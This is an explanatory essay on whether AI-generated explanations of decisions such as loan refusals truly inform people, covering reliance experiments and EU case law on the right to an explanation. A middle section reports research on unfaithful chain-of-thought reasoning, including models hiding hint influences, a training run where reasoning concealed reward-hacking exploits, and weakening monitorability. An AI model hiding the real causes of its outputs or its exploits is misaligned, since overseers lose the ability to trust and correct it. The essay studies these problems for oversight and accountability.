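The participants in Dublin's study only imagined losing, and real litigants have much more at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people were affected when UK justice bodies used AI to handle their cases.

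A drop in appeals can be good or bad, depending on which appeals disappear. Suppose a lender refuses 200 applicants, 30 of them by mistake. Without an explanation, half of those wrongly refused and half of the rest would appeal. The lender tests two letters, one soothing and one informative.

| Letter | Appeals from the 170 rightly refused | Appeals from the 30 wrongly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
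| None | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Soothing | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Informative | 56 | 24 | 80 |

Both letters prevent 20 appeals, so a lender that only counts appeals would think them equally good. The soothing letter puts off people with a good case as much as everyone else. The informative one puts off people who have no case and encourages those who do. A simple measure distinguishes them:

discernment = share of right decisions that people accept − share of wrong decisions that people accept

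With no letter, people accept half of each, so discernment is zero. It stays at zero with the soothing letter (60% − 60%) but rises to 47 percentage points with the informative one (67% − 20%). People who accept everything or reject everything also score zero.

The results announced in Dublin show that explanations reassure people who lose. But the results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they don't show whether those people should have been reassured.

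### Reasons with nothing in them

Some explanations persuade without containing any information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people using a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages, saying "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason, even though everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the person had a lot of pages, it didn't help.

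Eiband and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2019 with an app that recommended food. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, though the study had only 30 participants and could easily have missed a difference. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites both experiments as evidence that the presence of an explanation can change beliefs, whatever its quality.

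The photocopier result suggests that people pay more attention when more is at stake. This is mildly encouraging for loan applicants, but attention helps them only if the letter contains something they can check.

### Agreeing with good and bad advice

Most experiments on persuasion by AI explanations study people who use a system's advice, such as loan officers, rather than people the decision is about. A great advantage of these experiments is that the researchers know which advice was wrong.

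*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports an influential early test. About 100 people in each group judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised this to 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, as identified by LIME, the figure was 88%, which wasn't significantly different. People did better with the highlighting when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

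The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, a person rather than LIME chose which words to highlight. In the second, people saw evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. The researchers devised the second remedy after a pilot in which always showing both sides seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Neither remedy significantly improved accuracy.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, similarly concluded that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what people achieve with the AI's prediction alone.

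Marusich and colleagues tested whether fluent prose would do better. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

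The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often. This effect was clearest for the neutral explanations, so an explanation can persuade without a persuasive style. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants found out after every case whether they had been right, so they had a better chance than most loan officers to learn when to doubt the AI.

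Explanations don't always increase agreement with an AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so even a large drop wouldn't have shown that people were thinking more carefully.

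*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, and could revise their answer after each.

Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

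In a second experiment, 100 people worked on similar puzzles with an AI that was right six times out of ten. People who read a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they found the right answer themselves only 16.2% of the time. People who instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and found the right answer themselves 37.5% of the time when it was wrong.

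Each group had only 20 people and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. Cohen and colleagues originally called the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance, according to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They dropped both the title and the general claim in August 2026.

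The two rates also show why overall accuracy can mislead. It is calculated as follows:

accuracy = share of AI answers that are right × agreement + share that are wrong × recovery

In this experiment, that gives 57% for the group with explanations and 60.5% for the group with probabilities. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 81% and 74%. The explanations would look better, even though their readers would still miss most of the AI's mistakes. A bank with an accurate model could honestly report that explanations improve its officers' decisions, while the few customers it treats wrongly are worse off.

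### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that explanations inevitably make people defer to AI. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, explanations have often failed to help because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

Five studies tested this theory with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A route drawn on a maze is easy to check, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that the results supported the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when they could earn more by doing well. The 2024 paper adds that the theory doesn't apply to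 all work with AI. One obvious limit is that a loan application, unlike a maze, doesn't contain everything needed to check the answer.

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues fits the theory. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
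|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both rates, which persuasion alone wouldn't do. They were also the only kind of help that made people more accurate than the AI by itself. This is probably because an LSAT question states all the relevant facts, so a reader can follow the argument and notice where it goes wrong. With the visual puzzles, checking a description of the pattern may have been as hard as solving the puzzle. People with the best explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

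These explanations were arguments for a particular answer, and readers could judge them without knowing how the AI had produced the answer. By contrast, an applicant refused a loan can check only part of the lender's explanation. If the letter states the formula, they can check the arithmetic and notice a wrong savings figure, but they can't tell whether the lender used that formula or whether savings are related to repayment.

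### Arguments for false conclusions

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI argues for something false. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half the participants also read a reason for the verdict, written by GPT-3, an older language model. The AI's verdict was wrong about half the time, and in those cases the reason supported the wrong verdict.

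An AI's explanation can mislead people even if it contains true facts. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames vaccine production for climate change and names two processes that manufacturers do use, though nobody has evidence that these processes emit much greenhouse gas.

The researchers estimated that a wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

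Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison, which they hadn't planned in advance, is less convincing because honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

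People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading such an explanation.

When the stated reason didn't support the verdict, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when it did. For true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. So people don't accept just any reason, though the studies of empty explanations might suggest they do. But people who can spot a gap in an argument may still miss a false premise, and a lender's letter can be logical and still give the wrong cause.

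### Explanations from the party being judged

An organisation can make an unfair model's explanations look innocent. According to *When AI Persuades* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues showed that post-hoc explanations can mislead even experts when designed to do so. This doesn't mean that many organisations do it, but an auditor who sees only the explanations can't tell which ones do. An innocent-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence of fairness when it comes from the organisation under investigation.

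An explanation is useful as a claim that an auditor can test by rerunning the model with a different input. The auditor needs access to the model that made the real decisions and has to choose the cases, because a lender that chooses them can avoid cases where the explanation might fail.

Letters can also become misleading without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a lender tries ten wordings and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. Every wording may be true, but this process favours the one that best discourages people from complaining, including those with a good case. Choosing letters by surveys of trust or satisfaction has the same flaw.

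Discernment would be a better target, but measuring it requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A lender can't easily find out which refused applicants would have repaid, but it can check whether it used the right data and followed its own rule. Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and compare how often applicants had accepted the right ones and the wrong ones. If 15% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 30 wrong ones, enough to reveal a large difference in acceptance but not a small one.

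A decision and its explanation can also be wrong independently. A lender may be right to refuse someone because of a recent default, but send a letter giving low savings as the reason. The applicant loses nothing by accepting the refusal, but could waste a year saving if they believe the letter. In the headline experiment, every deceptive reason came with a wrong verdict, so the results can't show how people react to a false reason for a right decision.

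Researchers could test whether explanations inform people or merely persuade them by showing volunteers true and false explanations of the same loan refusals and recording which ones they believe. The volunteers would probably struggle to tell them apart unless they could also run the model on inputs they chose, because the wording of a refusal letter doesn't show which formula the lender used.

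## Whether a language model's own account gives the causes of its answer

Someone has to compute or write an explanation for a credit formula's decisions. But a lender that uses a large language model to decide on applications can also have the model write the refusal letters. This costs almost nothing, and the letters will be fluent whether or not they are true.

When a language model refuses a loan and then writes a letter explaining why, the letter is a second output of the same system and need not match what caused the refusal. A model that refused an applicant partly because of their postcode may still give low savings as the reason, because it learned to write explanations from ones people wrote, and a lender would usually mention low savings.

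Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. The model goes on to use this text as input, so the text can help cause the answer, which a letter written afterwards can't. But it can still leave out what mattered. A postcode might lead the model to write a paragraph that dwells on low savings, and the paragraph might then lead to a refusal:

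postcode → stated reasoning → refusal

An experimenter who deleted the paragraph would find that it affected the decision, but nobody who read it would learn about the postcode.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can check for such omissions by planting a cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
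2. Pick a wrong answer at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Count the hint as an influence if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

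Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models picked up the pattern, and their written reasoning supported wrong answers without mentioning it. The biases they tested reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of difficult tasks.

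Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young used the same six kinds of hint and found 10,276 answers that the hints had influenced. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test, so the higher rates don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young attributes the difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 scores to more explicit hints, a broader definition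 of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

The measured rate at which a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For the hint about the professor, a check that mostly searched for keywords gave a rate of 97.3%. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9%. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, a letter that mentions an applicant's postcode in passing but gives their savings as the reason for the decision would pass a keyword check for the postcode.

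The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for hints claiming that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. Some of the 650 switches to the hinted answer may have happened by chance. Moving the target answer to the top of the list had little influence, but the model still switched to it 186 times. If 186 of the 650 switches were chance, and the reasoning in those cases rightly didn't credit the hint, the rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50%.

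A lender also can't tell from the acknowledgement rate alone how much hidden influence to expect. Seed-1.6-Flash followed 22.4% of hints and acknowledged 39.7% of those, while Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% and acknowledged 68.3%. For both models, roughly 14% of hinted questions ended in a changed answer with no acknowledgement of the hint.

Customers would normally see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so the result doesn't establish Young's view that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But a lender can't assume that the letter will include everything in the reasoning.

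### Whether the stated reasoning affects the answer

Another test is to change the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, added mistakes to and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also plants errors in the reasoning and checks their effect on what follows. It concludes that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. If a model can do a sum without writing anything down, a mistake in the written version needn't change its answer. Many credit decisions use only a few numbers, so the written reasoning may have little effect on the decision.

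Models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied this ability and the ability to control what the reasoning contains, both of which could make written reasoning less revealing. The first improved as models became better at predicting text in their initial training. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that models wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team anticipated.

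Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its stated reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental run in which the training put pressure on the reasoning text. Among cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, the share in which its reasoning didn't mention the exploit rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed roughly constant. A lender that trained its model to write reasons customers like would apply similar pressure.

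A model's stated reasoning can still be useful for oversight. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a supervisor who watches thousands of cases can miss some and still discover that a model misbehaves, whereas a refused applicant needs the account of their own case to be right.

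### Intervening on internal states

Researchers can set aside the model's stated reasons and experiment on the network itself. In activation patching, they run the model on the refused applicant's file, then on the same file with a different postcode, and record the activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce. Then they repeat the first run, but replace one component's activations with those from the second. If the refusal turns into an approval, that component carries the effect of the postcode.

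By patching many components, researchers look for a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a graph of parts that interact causally to produce a behaviour. Karimi counts this as successful causal discovery, but would use causal abstraction to make the result readable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed that approach to define when a short description of a network is a correct one. A simple causal model H is an abstraction of a network N if there is a translation τ from N's internal states to H's variables such that, for every matching intervention i,

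τ(N after intervention i) = H after intervention τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

We might claim that a network computing the lender's score first turns savings into points, P = 2S, and then adds income. The refused applicant has an income of 30 and 30 savings points. Another applicant has savings of 25 and therefore 50 points. Under this simple model, the refused applicant would score 30 + 50 = 80 with the other applicant's points. To test the claim, researchers copy the states that supposedly hold P from the other applicant's run into the refused applicant's run and check whether the network also gives 80. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the simple model agree.

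Experiments on a model's internals can contradict its own account of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's descriptions but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. The method it described is valid and gives the right answer, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the model had used a different one.

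### Several mechanisms for the same network

Explaining an answer from the model's internals has its own problem, because more than one explanation can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and so did several ways of matching one algorithm to parts of the network.

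The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit of the network holds I, another holds 2S, and the output is their sum. A second account is that the network first computes total wealth, T = I + S, and then adds savings again. In this account, T corresponds to the first unit plus half the second. For the refused applicant, T is 45 and S is 15. If we replace T with the average applicant's 75 and leave S unchanged, the second account predicts a score of 75 + 15 = 90. In the network, the second unit stays at 30, so the first has to be 60, and the output is also 90. The predictions match for every other swap too, so both accounts are perfect abstractions of the same network.

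*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in existing language models by testing every subset of a particular group of neurons. Two standard ways of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and replacing their values with those from another input, gave results that disagreed completely for the same neurons. Feature attribution has the same problem because its scores depend on what counts as the absence of an input.

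Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They also point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary kinds of test, which should eliminate some candidate explanations.

The pragmatic reply works for the applicant, because savings count double on both accounts and anyone can confirm this by changing the savings entry. It works less well for a developer who wants to remove the effect of postcodes by editing the network, because the accounts differ on which internal quantity to edit.

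### Training models to describe themselves

A model's account of itself contains some information that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps other models predict what the first model will do. It then swaps each explanation for one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more in every family of models, even Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 models don't write out hidden reasoning, so the advantage can't come only from having seen such reasoning.

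Training can build on this advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes models to predict the results of experiments on their internals, including activation patching. A model learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it, even when the others were more capable. However, the models often lacked this ability before training. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so strictly speaking the trained copy explains the original rather than itself.

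*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers can't prepare correct explanations once and reuse them, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how a particular model's decisions change under intervention. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs approximately correct explanations, for example by finding the word that most influenced a prediction, and trains the model to produce them.

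Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a second model to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The second model reads the first model's reasoning about a question that contains a hint, then predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful and becomes a training example. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence.

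In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning but gave a different reason for agreeing, that the offence was minor. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to the user's view. The training aims only to make the model report the user's influence accurately, not to remove that influence.

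On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the judge caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of accuracy in one measure:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

In another experiment, this rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. The gap is striking because every question had just two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The training seems to teach models to report influences that come in a familiar form. Its effect carried over to new hints, but Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and ordinary variations on a question, and an applicant's postcode is more like an ordinary variation than a planted hint. When they trained on ordinary variations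 directly, predictions improved by only about two percentage points.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. It needs neither a judge nor correct answers. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly without mentioning what caused it. For example, a paragraph about low savings that always precedes a refusal is highly informative about the refusal, even if the applicant's postcode led to both.

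### What applicants and regulators can do with these accounts

If a language model only writes the letter explaining a decision that another program made, it has no special access to how that program reached it. It can describe only the information it is given, such as feature scores. Whether a model can accurately report its own workings matters only when the same model made the decision.

Even then, an applicant can conclude little from what the letter leaves out. Suppose a postcode changes one decision in ten, and the account never mentions it in the other nine. If the account mentions the postcode in 70% of the affected cases, the rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning in Young's test, the chance that an unmentioned postcode mattered falls from 10% to about 3%. At 29%, the rate for final answers, it falls only to about 7%.

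A letter that does mention the postcode is much more useful. The explanation might be wrong, but it gives the applicant a specific reason to demand a review, and an auditor can test it by changing the postcode.

The auditor has to run this test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same application. If the model refuses an application in 60 runs out of 100, but in only 20 out of 100 when the postcode is changed, the postcode has a large effect, whatever reasons the model gives. This is stronger evidence than any account the model writes, and the auditor can get it without understanding the network. Activation patching requires specialists and access to the model's internals, so it is more realistic for developers than for someone appealing against a refusal.

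Regulators may not be able to see a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, in May 2026, OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A lender using such a vendor's model may therefore have no full record to give a regulator, and a summary could also omit the cause of the model's answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a chain of five conditions for relying on a model's visible reasoning, the last being that a monitor catches harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators fail together, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down. Such indicators would help a regulator decide whether to accept a model's reasoning as evidence. For a bank, the regulator would also want results on credit files, since a model that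 reliably reports a planted hint in an exam question may still fail to mention that a postcode affected its credit decision.

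## What the law requires an explanation to contain

In the European Union, a lender must explain to refused applicants the procedure it actually applied. Sending them whatever its model writes about itself doesn't meet this duty. The Court of Justice of the European Union set this standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

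An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

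The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't enable her to understand how her score was produced. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK sued over that decision.

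The Vienna court that heard the new case appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers. She had good reason to check them, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the company had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

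### The procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. Górski notes that scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation.

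The Court of Justice of the European Union found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. It reasoned that the information is meant to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it.

A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company has to explain even a complicated system. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used the data. In CK's case, the company also had to explain why the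 actual profile differed from the result it had given her.

The judges suggested one way to do some of this. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The national court may decide whether to adopt this suggestion, which concerns profiling of this kind and doesn't establish a general rule that one counterfactual statement is always enough.

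The judgment does not forbid formulas either. The judges objected to formulas that are neither concise nor intelligible, but the lender's rule of adding income to twice savings is concise and intelligible. A letter that gave this rule, the applicant's recorded income and savings, and the resulting sum would probably comply.

### Whether scores or counterfactuals are enough

We can test whether a program used someone's savings by changing the savings entry and running the program again. Saying that the program "used" the savings is therefore a claim about what caused the model's output, and feature scores can be wrong about that.

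Suppose an applicant has an income of 20 and savings of 25. The score is 20 + 2 × 25 = 70, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant has an income of 50 and the same savings, so the intervened version of SHAP gives −30 for income and 0 for savings. A letter that listed only inputs with nonzero SHAP values would omit savings, even though they supplied 50 of the applicant's 70 points and another 5 in savings would have secured the loan. The conditional version can make the opposite mistake and include an input the lender doesn't use, as it did for the lender that never reads savings.

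Feature scores also don't show how the inputs combine, for instance whether a lender refuses applicants with either of two problems or only applicants with both.

A counterfactual statement closely matches the judges' remark about variation. But the original applicant couldn't learn from "savings of 25 would have been enough" that the lender also used their income. The lender would have to add a list of the data it used and a short account of how each item counts towards the decision. With those additions, a plain counterfactual seems adequate, provided the lender doesn't present it as advice.

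The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. A simplified formula like those LIME fits may describe a procedure that nobody applied, and the judgment sets no limit on how much an approximation may differ from the actual procedure. A language model's explanation plainly fails the requirement if it attributes a refusal to low savings when the applicant's postcode caused it.

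None of this requires a claim about the world, so even the lender that penalises people born on a Tuesday could comply. But its practice would conflict with Article 18(3) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes. The article requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This limits the grounds a lender may use, whether or not anybody asks for an explanation.

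The judgment is weakest on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true, because otherwise companies could send false ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that she has a separate right to see her personal data and make sure they are correct. She can use that right to find a wrong date of birth, but not to find out whether the company used the formula it described. The judges didn't grant her the list of other scores that the expert thought she needed.

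### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state can't decide in advance how two sets of rights should be balanced in a particular case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of it, but the company can't cite secrecy as a reason to tell them nothing.

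American judges have been more accommodating. Górski cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), in which the courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS program's workings because the decision had a separate rationale.

Before the 2025 judgment, according to Górski, European courts had mostly settled on letting companies keep source code and exact parameters secret if they disclosed the categories of data, the main factors, the purpose of the system and the role of automation. A counterfactual fits this compromise well because it gives a result without revealing the formula. But several counterfactuals together can reveal the formula, so an authority may have to decide how many a person can receive.

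The procedure is also slow. More than five years after she won a final ruling, CK was still in court over what the company had to tell her. Most people would give up sooner over a phone contract, and a company that expects this has little reason to comply quickly.

### Who has to explain, and when

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the customer. The agency then has to explain the score. Before this ruling, the agency could claim that it had decided nothing, while a phone operator that bought the score to decide whether to offer a contract didn't know how the score came about.

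Other laws apply in different circumstances and require different contents.

| Law | When it applies | What the person must learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for that person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision |
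| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system significantly affects someone, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons |

The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, matters most to refused borrowers. A lender might avoid the GDPR right by giving a loan officer a real part in each decision, but this wouldn't avoid the directive, which applies even when only part of the assessment is automated.

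The directive is still vague about what an explanation must contain. Górski thinks "logic" could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a set of formulas, and argues it should include a justification. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment is the best available guide.

That judgment also casts doubt on some earlier national rulings. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much weight each factor has across all cases. These general weights may not explain a particular result. In Górski's example, income has half the weight overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. The right the EU judges described covers the result as well as the mechanism, so an explanation containing only general weights now looks insufficient.

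The directive's phrase "effects on the decision" raises a causal question that tests of the model alone can't answer. Suppose a loan officer sees our applicant's score of 60, notices that they have just changed jobs, and refuses the loan. The score affected the decision if the officer would have approved the same applicant with a score of 80. Rerunning the lender's program wouldn't show this, because the officer made the decision and the lender can't replay that decision with a different score.

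It could report how officers usually behave. If they approve only 2 in every 100 applicants whom the program rejects, the score almost always decides the outcome. This is useful to know, but the applicant may be one of the few for whom the officer's own view was decisive.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act raises the same difficulty, because it requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, to explain the system's role in the decision. According to *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provision covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except those under point 2.

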